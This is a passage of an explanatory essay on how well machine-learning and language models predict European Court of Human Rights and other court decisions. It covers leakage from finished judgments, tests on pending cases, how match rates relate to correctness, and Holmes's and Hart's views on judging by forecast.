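In the invented example, the first judgment scored 2.5. Suppose the court had instead rejected that complaint, and the drafter had therefore covered the time in custody only briefly. The text now mentions police custody, a medical report and the applicant's life sentence once each. The score drops to −0.4, so the model outputs "no violation". The events are the same in both versions. The model would match the court's decision both times, but only because the drafting reflected that decision.

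This is leakage, and it is hard to remove because it is spread through the whole narrative. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the court might tailor its account of the facts to the outcome it preferred. They had no access to the applications or the parties' briefs, so they used the published judgments as a "(crude) proxy". They claimed only that if the two kinds of text are similar enough, the same method could forecast outcomes from applications and briefs.

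They gave three reasons to think the proxy was reasonable. The court has limited powers to investigate and usually relies on facts established by national courts. It can't openly show bias, so it has to present the facts neutrally. The parties seldom dispute the facts in this section, only their legal significance. These are good reasons to think the facts are accurate, but weaker reasons to think the court would have selected and emphasized the same facts if it had decided the other way. This matters because a model that counts phrases depends on selection and emphasis.

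Aletras and colleagues also left more direct evidence of some outcomes in the text. They removed the operative provisions but kept the section on the law, where the court sometimes refers to its own findings. In *Palau-Martinez v. France* (2003), one paragraph of that section begins by noting that the court has found a violation of Articles 8 and 14. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues say in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* that passages like this made the earlier results too optimistic. But such passages can't explain the 76 percent accuracy that the model achieved from the circumstances section alone.

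### More cases, later cases and the judges' surnames

Before that paper, Medvedeva's group at the University of Groningen published a larger study online in 2019. They downloaded the court's English-language judgments up to September 2017 and trained a separate support vector machine for each of nine articles, again with equal numbers of violations and non-violations. This time they left out the section on the law, the verdict, any separate opinions and the names of the judges.

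The average match rate was 75 percent. For Articles 3, 6 and 8 it was 77 percent on 1,942 cases, close to the 79 percent that Aletras and colleagues reported on 584. The Groningen team could not reproduce that earlier figure. They did not know exactly which cases the earlier study had used, and its methods consistently scored lower when they applied them to samples of the same size or larger. *The Judge Variable* (2025), a paper on how much outcomes depend on who is judging, notes that other critics also found lower accuracy on larger sets of cases.

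A second experiment tested how well models trained on older cases classified newer ones. In the main experiment, as in the study by Aletras and colleagues, the researchers had split the cases at random. Now, for the three articles with the most data, they trained on judgments up to 2013 and tested on judgments from 2014–2015 and 2016–2017. They also trained a model on judgments up to 2005 and tested it on those from 2016–2017. The average match rate fell from 77 percent to between 58 and 68 percent, and it was lower when more time separated the training and test cases.

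Some of that fall might be due to having fewer cases to train on. To check, the team cut the random-split training set to the same size as the set of cases up to 2013. The match rate barely changed, so the passage of time must account for most of the fall over the shorter gaps. They had no such check for the ten-year gap, where the training set for Article 3 shrank from 356 cases to 112. One plausible reason for the decline is that disputes change. For instance, Article 8 protects correspondence, and people correspond very differently now than they did forty years ago.

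In the third experiment, the team replaced the text with the surnames of the judges who had sat on each case, drawn from a list of 185. The average match rate was 65 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, and was ten points lower than with the text.

The labels in this experiment record how the whole panel decided, not how each judge voted. The Polish judge Lech Garlicki sat on 38 panels in the data that found no violation of Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, and on six that found one. His name would therefore count towards a prediction of "no violation" even if he had dissented every time. A judge's surname can also reveal which country is accused, because the judge from that country always sits on the panel.

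### Neural models and misleading cues

A support vector machine that counts phrases ignores most of their context. In *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) tried neural networks that take context into account. Several were based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT represents each word in a way that depends on the words around it, so "sentence" has different representations in "life sentence" and "the last sentence of the letter". Researchers fine-tune BERT on their own task, as Stiglitz did with Llama.

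BERT can process only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and the facts of a judgment are usually much longer. Chalkidis and colleagues therefore built a hierarchical version. It processes each numbered paragraph of the facts separately, and another layer learns how much weight to give each paragraph when combining them to predict the verdict.

They also had their model predict whether the court had found a violation of any article, rather than of one particular article. This let them pool about 11,000 cases from across the Convention. According to Medvedeva and colleagues, the hierarchical model was trained on judgments up to 2013 and reached a macro F-score of 0.82 on those from 2014 to 2018. A version of BERT trained on legal texts later reached 0.83.

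*The Judge Variable* reports the 0.82 as an accuracy of 82 percent, but it is a macro F-score, which is a different measure. For each outcome, the F-score combines how often the model is right when it predicts that outcome (precision) with the share of cases with that outcome that it finds (recall). The macro F-score is the average for the two outcomes, weighted equally even if one is rare. If 60 percent of cases are violations, always guessing "violation" is right 60 percent of the time but has a macro F-score of only about 0.38, because it finds no non-violations. The macro F-score therefore protects well against a high base rate inflating the result. It does not correct for leakage, which is still a concern because Chalkidis and colleagues also took their facts from finished judgments.

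A more powerful model can also learn more powerful shortcuts, such as relying on who the applicants were or where they came from. To prevent this, Chalkidis and colleagues tried removing names and places from the text. Medvedeva and colleagues kept this information. They argued that removing it makes sense for a system meant to decide cases, but that a forecaster should be free to use the fact that some countries often violate a particular right.

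Santosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction*, went further than deleting words. They used legal expertise to identify information that helped to predict outcomes in the data but was legally irrelevant, then used a technique called adversarial training to teach the model not to use it. If the misleading cue is the accused country, for example, a second, smaller model is trained to predict the country from the main model's internal representation of the case. The main model is rewarded for predicting the outcome and penalised whenever the second model predicts the country correctly, so its representation gradually reveals less about the country.

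Santosh and colleagues then compared the passages their model relied on with those that legal experts had marked as important. The adjusted model's passages matched the experts' more closely than those of a model trained only to predict outcomes, which makes it more useful for learning which facts matter. But the passages still came from the court's own account of the facts, so the model was not forecasting decisions.

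### Three tasks called prediction

Lawyers use "prediction" for statements about the future, but computer scientists often use it for any output a model produces for a case it has not seen, even if the case ended years ago. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023), another paper from Medvedeva's group, tries to clear up the confusion by separating three tasks.

Outcome identification means finding the verdict in a text that states it, such as a complete judgment. This is useful for turning thousands of judgments into a database, and a model should do it almost perfectly. Outcome categorisation means sorting finished judgments by outcome after the verdict has been removed, though the remaining text was written with the outcome known. Forecasting means predicting the outcome using only information from before the decision.

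By this standard, Aletras and colleagues and Chalkidis and colleagues were categorising outcomes. So was the Groningen team, even when it trained its model on cases up to 2013 and tested it on later ones. For a case from 2016, the model's input was still the account of the facts that the court published in its 2016 judgment.

Categorisation can be useful because it can show which facts or phrases go with which outcomes across more judgments than any lawyer could read. Readers don't need it to find out who won, because each judgment states the verdict.

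### Testing on pending applications

To forecast Strasbourg cases, Medvedeva and colleagues used communicated cases, which are documents the court publishes before it decides. When an application looks serious enough, the court sends the accused government a summary of the facts as the applicant tells them, along with questions to answer. In *Arki v. Hungary*, for example, it asked whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment. The court often publishes these documents years before its judgment, but it produces them for only about 15 to 20 percent of applications.

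The researchers linked each communicated case to its eventual outcome and ran the same test twice, once on the communicated cases and once on the facts sections of the final judgments in those cases. They tried three kinds of model (a support vector machine, the hierarchical version of BERT and the version trained on legal texts) and always tested on judgments from a later year than any in the training set.

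| Year of judgment | Always guess "violation" | Best model, facts from the judgment | Best model, communicated case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| 2019 | 58% | 92% | 67% |
| 2020 | 67% | 62% | 65% |

The best model scored 19 points lower in 2018 and 25 points lower in 2019 when it worked from the earlier document. It still got around 40 to 50 more cases right each year, out of more than 500, than always guessing "violation" would have, so the communicated cases did contain useful information. Medvedeva and colleagues had balanced the training set, so the models could not learn that "violation" was the safer guess. The models might have done a little better if the training set had reflected how common violations are.

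The neural models also lost their advantage over the support vector machine on the communicated cases. The hierarchical model scored 92 percent on the facts from the 2019 judgments, compared with 79 percent for the support vector machine, but on the communicated cases it scored 65 percent, compared with 67. The patterns that helped the neural models classify the finished judgments were either missing from the earlier documents or much harder to find there.

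To test whether length explained the result, the researchers cut the facts in the judgments, which average about 2,000 words, to the length of the communicated cases, which average about 1,800. They ran the support vector machine again, and the scores hardly changed. They concluded that the court's final decision affects how it formulates the facts.

They also discuss another difference between the documents. A communicated case gives only the applicant's side. By the time of the judgment, the government has replied and the court has looked into the dispute, so the facts section may be more accurate and complete. Some of the 19 to 25 points may therefore come from evidence that emerged later, and some from how the court wrote up the facts once it knew the result. The experiment can't separate the two. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who wants a forecast at the time of communication,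 because neither the later evidence nor the court's write-up is available yet.

For 2020, every model scored below the 67 percent that always guessing "violation" would have achieved, and the models that used the judgments did worst. The support vector machine found 93 percent of the non-violations in the 2020 judgments but only 46 percent of the violations. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length of the cases, their vocabulary, the mix of countries and the court's policies, and found no explanation. They treated the year as an anomaly. But a lawyer using the system in 2020 would not have known that, so the year should still count when judging how reliable these forecasts are.

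Medvedeva's group also built a public website, JURI Says, which forecasts pending cases from the same kind of document. Her doctoral thesis, *Identification, Categorisation and Forecasting of Court Decisions* (Medvedeva, 2022), presents it as a response to the many systems that claim to forecast but can't. The 2021 paper reports an accuracy of around 70 percent for the site, while *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reports 75 percent.

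### How much of the research forecasts anything

Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers, published between 2014 and August 2023, that claimed to predict court decisions. At least 27 were about the European Court of Human Rights, and one of those reported an accuracy of 98 percent. Only 12 papers, about 7 percent, used information available before the decision, and only seven of the 12 worked from text. Three more might have qualified, but the reviewers couldn't tell because the data were private.

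The 12 papers covered nine courts and reported scores between 56 and 79 percent. One of them describes the random forest that Katz and colleagues built for the US Supreme Court. Among the papers that used text, only the one behind JURI Says reported an accuracy above 70 percent.

The count depends on the reviewers' judgement about which data are suitable, and they admit that they may have missed some papers, though they would have to have missed many to change the overall result. Most researchers in the field use the same sets of past judgments, which makes it easy to compare models. But a gain of two points on such a set doesn't show that a model has become better at forecasting. Medvedeva and McBride know of no research in which such a gain did show this. The 2019 results suggest that better scores on past judgments may not mean better forecasts, since the model that did best on judgments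 did no better than the simplest one on communicated cases.

They object to testing a model on finished judgments, but not to training it on them, since the judgments may well contain useful patterns. They also think researchers should begin by deciding who would use the system and when. An applicant deciding whether to apply to the Strasbourg court has her own account of events and the rulings of her national courts, perhaps in Turkish or Polish. She doesn't have a communicated case, because the Strasbourg court won't write one until long after she applies, if at all. So even the 65 to 68 percent from the Groningen tests doesn't show how good a forecast she could get.

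### Current language models

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 on recent cases under Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. They asked it to write a legal assessment as well as a verdict, and tried three sets of instructions. One gave little guidance, one set out the court's four-step test for such cases, and one supplied the court's guide to Article 10.

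The model matched the court's decisions about as often as always guessing "violation" would have. The court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases (77 percent). Two of the three versions of the model also got 17 right, and the version with the least guidance got 18 (82 percent).

Raina and colleagues call the task forecasting, but by Medvedeva's definitions it is categorisation. The model received the facts and the relevant law as the judgment presented them. It also received a list of the earlier cases the court cited in its reasoning, which nobody could have had before the decision. The cases dated from April 2025 onwards and the model's training data ran to the end of August 2025, so about half of the judgments could have been in the data. The researchers chose recent cases because early experiments showed that models had memorised well-known ones. Even with these possible advantages,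 the model did no better than a rule that ignores the case.

The written assessments were better than one might expect from those scores. Three senior law students graded them against the court's reasoning, and the version with the four-step test averaged 4.45 out of 5 for thoroughness, compared with 3.95 for the version with little guidance. The model's assessments were graded about the same whether or not its verdict matched the court's, averaging 4.27 when it did and 4.20 when it didn't. But nearly all the grades were close to the top of the scale, which makes any relationship between the quality of the assessments and the verdicts hard to detect.

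One of the cases, *Tergek v. Türkiye*, was about a prison that withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The court found this proportionate because checking large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages would have unreasonably burdened staff. The model's assessments missed this practical point. One also leaned towards finding the restriction unlawful, partly because a lower Turkish court had done so, although Türkiye's Constitutional Court had overturned that ruling. The Strasbourg court accepted the restriction as lawful because the parties had not disputed its lawfulness, but this was in their submissions, which the model did not have.

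*How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) goes beyond yes-or-no verdicts with a benchmark for predicting how much money the court awards applicants for harm other than financial loss.

The comparison on communicated cases is still the most informative test of whether models can forecast if the court will find a violation, but its models are several years old. A current language model might do much better with the same documents, since it could draw on a broad knowledge of the court's case law. It would need to be tested on pending cases, as Medvedeva and McBride recommend. The court could take years to decide those cases, and newer models would be available by then.

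## Why matching a court's decisions differs from deciding correctly

Even if a model predicted courts' decisions in pending cases well, we wouldn't know how often its answers were correct, because courts sometimes decide cases wrongly. But if we knew how often the judges were right, we could work out upper and lower limits on how often the model was right.

### From match rate to correctness rate

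Suppose every case has two possible outcomes and exactly one of them is right. Let m be the share of cases in which the model matches the court's decision, and q the share of the same cases that the court decides correctly. The model is right when it matches a correct decision or disagrees with a wrong one, since the only alternative to a wrong outcome is the right one.

Let x be the share of cases in which the judges are right and the model matches them. The other three shares follow from it:

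- judges right, model differs: q − x
- judges wrong, model matches: m − x
- judges wrong, model differs: 1 − m − q + x

The model is right in the share x and in the last share on the list, so:

model's correctness rate = x + (1 − m − q + x) = 1 − m − q + 2x

None of the four shares can be negative. This means that x can't be larger than m or q, and can't be smaller than m + q − 1. Putting the smallest and largest possible values of x into the formula gives the range:

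m + q − 1 ≤ model's correctness rate ≤ 1 − |m − q|

The term |m − q| is the size of the gap between the two rates. The lower bound holds when m + q is at least 1, as it will be for any model and court worth discussing.

Aletras and colleagues reported a model that matched the Strasbourg court's decisions 79 percent of the time. If, for illustration, the judges were right 90 percent of the time, then in 100 cases the court would make 10 errors and the model would differ from the court 21 times. How often the model is right depends on how many of those 21 differences are in the 10 cases the court got wrong.

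| Where the 21 departures fall | Court errors corrected | New errors | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on correct decisions | 0 | 21 | 69% |
| Independently of the court's errors | about 2 | about 19 | 73% |
| On as many court errors as possible | 10 | 11 | 89% |

In the middle row, the model departs from 21 percent of both the 90 right decisions and the 10 wrong ones. Even in the bottom row, the model is right slightly less often than the judges. The judges made only ten errors, so at least 11 of the model's 21 departures must be new mistakes. A model can be right more often than the judges only if it departs from their decisions less than twice as often as they err.

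Nobody knows the true value of q for the Strasbourg court. In *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*, Spencer (2007) tried to estimate it for criminal trials, using cases in which the judge recorded how he or she would have decided without a jury. In 290 trials from four American courts, judge and jury agreed 77 percent of the time. When they disagreed, one of them was wrong, so the less accurate of the two erred in at least 11.5 percent of all the trials. With further assumptions, Spencer estimated that 12 percent of the judges' verdicts and 17 percent of the juries' were wrong. He warns against applying these rates to other trials, because the courts were not a random sample and the judges' verdicts were hypothetical. Still, the estimates suggest that 90 percent is not an absurd figure for a trial judge's accuracy.

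Spencer also points out that judge and jury hear the same evidence and face the same community pressures, so they may make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes raise their agreement without making either more accurate. This is a bigger problem for an outcome predictor because it is trained on the court's own decisions, so its agreement with the court is much weaker evidence that the court was right than an independent observer's agreement would be.

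Some cases may also have no single right answer. Fischman, in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, separates error, where a decision conflicts with the result the law requires, from indeterminacy, where the law doesn't require a single result. He shows that we can't determine either rate from a record of decisions alone, even if the court assigns cases to judges at random. We can only rule out some combinations of the two rates. For example, if judges often disagree, either many cases are indeterminate or some judges are making errors, and the more cases we assume are indeterminate, the fewer errors we need to explain the disagreement.

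When a model departs from the court in an open case, it neither corrects the court nor makes a mistake. If 20 of the 100 Strasbourg cases were open, up to 20 of the 21 departures could fall in those cases. The bounds would then apply only to the other 80 cases, and we would need values of m and q for those 80 alone.

### A perfect predictor and a perfect judge

A perfect outcome predictor has a match rate of 100 percent, so it repeats all of the judges' errors. Both bounds then equal q, the share of cases the judges decide correctly. If the court wrongly rejected ten out of 100 applicants, the predictor would predict rejection for the same ten.

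If a court decides 10 of 100 cases wrongly, a perfect judge would match it in only 90. Each of the ten departures corrects an error but lowers the match rate. A rival model with a match rate of 95 percent would rank above the perfect judge, though it would be right in only 85 to 95 percent of cases. Training to match the court would push toward removing those ten departures. If it succeeded, the match rate would rise from 90 to 100 percent while the correctness rate fell from 100 to 90.

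Fischman describes an extreme case, a court whose two judges decide every case wrongly and in exactly the same way. They are perfectly consistent, and a good outcome predictor could match every decision they make. If a third judge joined who decided every case correctly, the court would become less consistent and more accurate, but a predictor trained on the first two judges' decisions would match none of hers.

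The match rate penalizes a model for answering correctly when the court errs. That penalty is acceptable in forecasting, because a lawyer advising a client wants to know when the court will probably get the case wrong. It becomes a problem when someone uses the match rate to decide which model would make the better judge.

### How a model of experts can beat the experts

A model trained on judges' decisions may decide some cases better than the judges did, because it doesn't reproduce its training labels perfectly, and some of what it fails to reproduce is better left out. For example, a judge may be stricter than usual one afternoon because she is tired. If nothing in the features records her tiredness, the model can't learn from it and will predict the decision she would usually make in such a case, which may be better than the one she actually made.

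Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested this idea on clinical psychologists. They had to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using the patients' scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a standard personality questionnaire. Each of 29 psychologists rated 861 patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the 11 weights that best reproduced that person's ratings from the scores. He built these models without using any information about which patients were really psychotic.

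The hospitals and clinics had recorded a diagnosis for each patient, so Goldberg could check both the psychologists and their models against it. He measured accuracy by correlation, where 0 means no relationship with the diagnosis and 1 means a perfect one. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical model 0.31, and 86 percent of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the patients and compared it with the psychologist on the rest, the model was still more accurate 72 percent of the time.

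A model of this kind loses something as well as gaining something. It removes the psychologist's inconsistency, but it also removes any skill that a simple weighted sum can't express, such as spotting a telling combination of scores. Goldberg's equations separate these two effects. With the average values from his study, they come to roughly:

psychologist's accuracy = 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.05 = 0.29

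model's accuracy = 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31

The 0.68 measures how closely the psychologist's weights agreed with the best possible weights, and the 0.46 measures how well the best possible weights predicted the diagnosis. The 0.77 measures how closely the psychologist stuck to his or her own weights. The extra skill contributed 0.05. Applying the weights consistently gained about 0.07, slightly more than the 0.05 lost by leaving out that skill.

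Two other results from the same study show the method's limits. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the average scored 0.35, and a model of the average scored 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random variation, so modelling had little left to improve. A simple formula based on the patients' diagnoses scored 0.44. Modelling a typical psychologist therefore improved accuracy by 0.03, while learning from the diagnoses improved it by 0.16. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning from the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges have "common misconceptions" about the evidence, a model of the judges will reproduce them.

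Nine years later, Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* presented five studies that had made the same comparison, including Goldberg's. Each had a criterion that didn't depend on the judgments being tested. Two asked students at different universities to predict the first-year grades of graduate students in Illinois. Another compared an Oregon admissions committee's ratings of applicants with the ratings staff later gave the same students. In the fifth, people estimated the value of ellipses that the experimenters had scored with a hidden formula. The figures are correlations with each study's criterion.

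| What people predicted | People | Model of the people | Random weights | Equal weights | Best linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (Illinois students) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Grades (Oregon students) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later staff ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

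The model was more accurate than the people in all five studies, sometimes by a wide margin. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers got 74 percent right and their models got 72 percent. When Goldberg rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and rebuilt the models, most of them were more accurate than the officers.

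For the random-weights column, Dawes and his colleague Corrigan chose weights by chance and fixed only their direction, so that higher test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour. Surprisingly, these models did about as well as the models of the people, and equal weights did better in every study. So the models of the people probably didn't succeed by capturing special knowledge of how much each fact should count. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which facts to look at and knowing whether each one counts for or against, but bad at combining them.

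That conclusion may not carry over fully to law, where the effect of one fact often depends on others. Whether the police had a warrant can decide one case but be irrelevant in the next because the occupant agreed to the search. A weighted sum can't capture this kind of dependence, but random forests and language models can learn it. However, models this flexible can also learn judges' more subtle mistakes along with their more subtle skills.

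### Judges, a model of the judges and bail

Bail decisions provide a test with real judges. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to jail or release the defendant until trial, based largely on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used New York City records to train an algorithm to predict whether released defendants would fail to appear in court. They also checked their results against re-arrests.

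"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" compared an algorithm's bail decisions with those of judges, although nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have fled. The study dealt with this partly by using differences between judges. It started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the algorithm choose which of these to jail as well, and compared the results with those of stricter judges who had similar caseloads. In one simulation, the algorithm could either reduce failures to appear in court by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing those failures.

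That algorithm was trained on what defendants did, so it wasn't an outcome predictor in the sense used here, but Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model that was. They trained it only on the judges' decisions to release or detain, then used it to choose whom to release. This predicted judge did better than the real judges, even though real judges can see things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the judges' inconsistency hurt their decisions more than their extra information helped.

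This is the strongest evidence that a model trained on judges' decisions can decide better than the judges, but the researchers could discover it only because they had an outside criterion in the records of missed court dates and re-arrests. If they had known only the judges' decisions, they would have scored the predicted judge by how often it matched them, and every improvement it made would have lowered its score.

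An outside criterion can also be used to assess judges' decisions to overrule an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could reject an algorithm's recommendation. When they did so, 90 percent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent were at least as accurate as the algorithm when they overruled it, but the rate at which judges agreed with the algorithm would not have identified them.

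Goldberg proposed his method for situations without a criterion to check judgments against. He argued that if models are more accurate than experts wherever researchers can check, they probably are elsewhere too. This is a reasonable argument, and it applies to courts. If much of the disagreement between judges is random, we should expect a good model of them to be right more often than a typical judge, even though we can't verify it. The argument is weaker if more of the judges' error is shared rather than random.

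### Random and shared errors

Judges disagree often enough for random variation to matter. Norris estimated in *Judicial Errors* that different judges would reach different results in at least 17 percent of Canadian refugee appeals, which is a lot when only 14 percent of appeals were approved on average.

Suppose a court hears many types of case, and a model can't distinguish between cases of the same type. Each decision has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. About 80 percent of past decisions within each type are therefore right, so a model that learns the majority answer for each type is always right. It still matches only about 80 percent of the court's decisions, because the rest are errors that it doesn't reproduce.

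Now suppose that in a tenth of the types, 80 percent of the judges make the same error, perhaps because they all learned the same mistaken reading of a statute. In the other types, the judges still err at random. The model learns the wrong answer for the affected types, so it is right in only 90 percent of cases. The judges are right in 74 percent, because they decide 80 percent of cases correctly in the ordinary types and 20 percent in the affected ones. But the model's match rate is still 80 percent, because in every type it gives the answer that 80 percent of the judges gave.

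| Share of case types with a shared error | Match rate | Judges right | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| One in ten | 80% | 74% | 90% |
| Half | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Six in ten | 80% | 44% | 40% |

No one can tell these courts apart by the match rate, or by a more sophisticated analysis of the same records, because every type of case in each court shows the same four-to-one split. The decisions don't show whether the four or the one had the law right.

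The table also supports the case for the model, which is right more often than the judges as long as the majority of judges is right in more than half of the types of case. Most people would expect a functioning court to meet that condition easily. But some litigants would be worse off. In a type of case where most judges share an error, one litigant in five used to get the right result by drawing a judge who didn't share it, and none would if the model decided.

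The invented court also suits modelling unusually well, because different judges decide many cases of each type. The Strasbourg court does receive many similar complaints, such as those about prison conditions, but the US Supreme Court hears few cases, so a model has far fewer comparable decisions to average. The justices' vote is also already a kind of average, and Goldberg found no gain from modelling the average of his 29 psychologists. He thought modelling might still help with a smaller group, so the votes of nine justices may contain some random error that a model could remove.

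Evidence also suggests that some of judges' errors aren't random. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. If one judge is too harsh on young defendants and another is too lenient, their mistakes may roughly cancel out in a model trained on both, but the model will reproduce excessive harshness that most judges share.

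Under certain conditions, inconsistency can even help correct a shared bias. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) mathematically models an employer's screener who chooses which job applicants to test. The screener prefers one group, although applicants from the other group are more likely to pass. A perfectly consistent screener might never send anyone from the second group to the test, so the data would not show that the preference is mistaken. An inconsistent screener occasionally sends some, and they do well. An algorithm that learns from the test results can then correct the bias. If the screener's choices aren't inconsistent enough, the algorithm preserves the bias or makes it worse.

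Cowgill's algorithm learns from the results of the test, but a model trained on court decisions has no such results to learn from. If nine judges in ten reject a certain kind of asylum claim and the tenth accepts it, the record contains the tenth judge's ruling but no later result showing that she was right. A model trained to match the court therefore learns to reject the claim.

### When a departure counts as an improvement

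To find out whether a model decides better than the judges, somebody has to assess the cases in which the two differ. They can ignore the cases in which the model and the judges agree, since both are right or both are wrong there. The difference in their correctness rates comes down to a subtraction:

model's correctness rate − judges' correctness rate = share of cases corrected − share of new errors

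In the Strasbourg example, this would mean assessing the 21 cases out of 100 where the model and the court disagreed. If the court was wrong in eight of them, the model was right in those eight and wrong in the other 13, so its accuracy was five percentage points lower than the judges'. The cases where they agreed matter only for measuring how often the model is right overall. A model could be more accurate than the judges and still share many of their mistakes.

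The assessment needs a standard that doesn't just repeat the judges' decisions. In bail cases, missed court dates and re-arrests provide one, although they don't measure everything that matters, such as the harm of jailing someone who would have returned. In criminal trials, DNA evidence sometimes shows later that a verdict was wrong. No later event shows whether a state violated the right to a fair trial. Legal experts could assess those cases without knowing which answer came from the court, but they might have learned the same mistaken reading of the law as the judges and so count the model's corrections as errors.

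The assessors would also have to decide how much each kind of error matters. Spencer estimates that the judges in his sample reached the wrong verdict in 12 percent of cases and the juries in 17 percent. But he also estimates that about 10 percent of the judges' verdicts were wrongful convictions, compared with 7 percent of the juries'. A model that gave the judges' verdicts instead of the juries' would be correct more often but would convict more innocent people. Anyone who thinks convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one could reasonably prefer the juries.

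## Whether judges should decide by forecast

If a model were right more often than the judges whose decisions it learned from, a court might want its judges to follow the model's forecasts. Lawyers argued about forecasting and judging long before such models existed, and much of the argument goes back to an 1897 lecture.

### Holmes and the bad man

Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge and later a US Supreme Court justice, argued in *The Path of the Law* that lawyers study law to predict what courts will do. Courts can take people's money or put them in jail, so people pay lawyers to tell them when this is likely to happen.

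Holmes asked his audience to look at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who doesn't care about right and wrong but wants to avoid prison and damages. This man cares about what the courts will do, not whether a rule follows from sound principles. Holmes said that he himself meant nothing more by "the law" than what the courts will do. On this view, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make you suffer if you do, or fail to do, a certain thing. For example, the duty to keep a contract is a prediction that you will have to pay damages if you break it.

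Holmes explained legal relevance in the same way. A lawyer doesn't mention that his client wore a white hat when he made a contract, because the courts will do the same thing whatever he wore. For the same reason, the hat wouldn't help a model predict the outcome. But if judges did rule against men in white hats, the hat would help, and Holmes's bad man would want to know about it.

Holmes did not want judges to decide by forecast. In the same lecture he said that judges have a duty to weigh what is good for society, and that by avoiding it they leave the real grounds of their decisions unstated. He found it "revolting" to keep a rule only because it dated from the time of Henry IV. A judge who followed a model of past rulings, regardless of the reasons behind them, would be doing what Holmes objected to.

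### Hart's reply

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known reply to Holmes's view of law. In the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, he argues that breaking a rule is both a sign that punishment will probably follow and a reason for it. He adds a simpler objection. If a duty were only a prediction of punishment, it would be a contradiction to say that a man has a duty to report for military service but, having bribed the police and the court, has no chance of being punished. Yet people say such things all the time, and we understand them.

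A later chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, applies this to judges. When a court states a rule, it is not forecasting its own behaviour. The legal philosopher John Finnis quotes Hart's remark that when a judge says a rule is valid, the statement is "not a prophecy of but part of the reason for his decision".

Suppose a judge decides a case by following a forecast of her own ruling. If a model gives her a 70 percent chance of reversing, she reverses, but she would have affirmed if it had favored affirming. The forecast can't help her find the right answer, because she would make either forecast come true by following it. First Things' *What Is Law?* makes a similar point about Holmes. A "good judge" who faces a disputed question wants to know which side the law supports, and telling him that the law is a prediction of what he will do doesn't help.

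Hart also compares an adult who moves a chess piece with a baby who happens to push it to the right square. The moves look identical, so a match rate would count both as successes, but only the adult is following a rule. We can tell because the adult would cite the rule if someone challenged the move, and would criticise other players for breaking it.

Litigants can still use forecasts. Hart accepts that private people and their advisers have good reason to predict what courts will do, and he thinks a guarded prediction is often the best answer a lawyer can give where the law is unsettled. He adds that many of these predictions work because judges treat rules as standards. In the same way, we can predict that a chess player will move the bishop diagonally because we know she accepts the rules of chess. Some outcome predictors, though, get part of their accuracy from facts that no judge would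 cite as a standard, such as the surnames of the judges on the panel.

Green (2014), in *Prediction Theories of Law and the Internal Point of View*, argues that prediction theories still pose an important challenge to Hart, because they deny that law can exist only if officials treat rules as standards. But even if Green is right about what law is, a judge still has to choose between the parties, and a theory that defines law as a prediction of her choice gives her no basis for choosing.

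Hart's reply works against a judge who forecasts her own ruling, but judges can also forecast how other judges would rule. When American federal courts have to apply state law on a point that the state's highest court hasn't settled, they openly ask how that court would probably rule. This isn't circular, because the state court's view doesn't depend on the federal judge's forecast. The federal judge also has a legal reason to make the forecast, since the state's highest court has the last word on state law. A judge who asks a model how her colleagues would probably rule has no such legal reason, though she might still think the answer would help her treat litigants equally.

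### A probability for the class and a decision in the case

Floris Bex and Henry Prakken, who study artificial intelligence and law, examine this hope in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2021). They first consider what a judge can learn from a forecast about the case in front of her.

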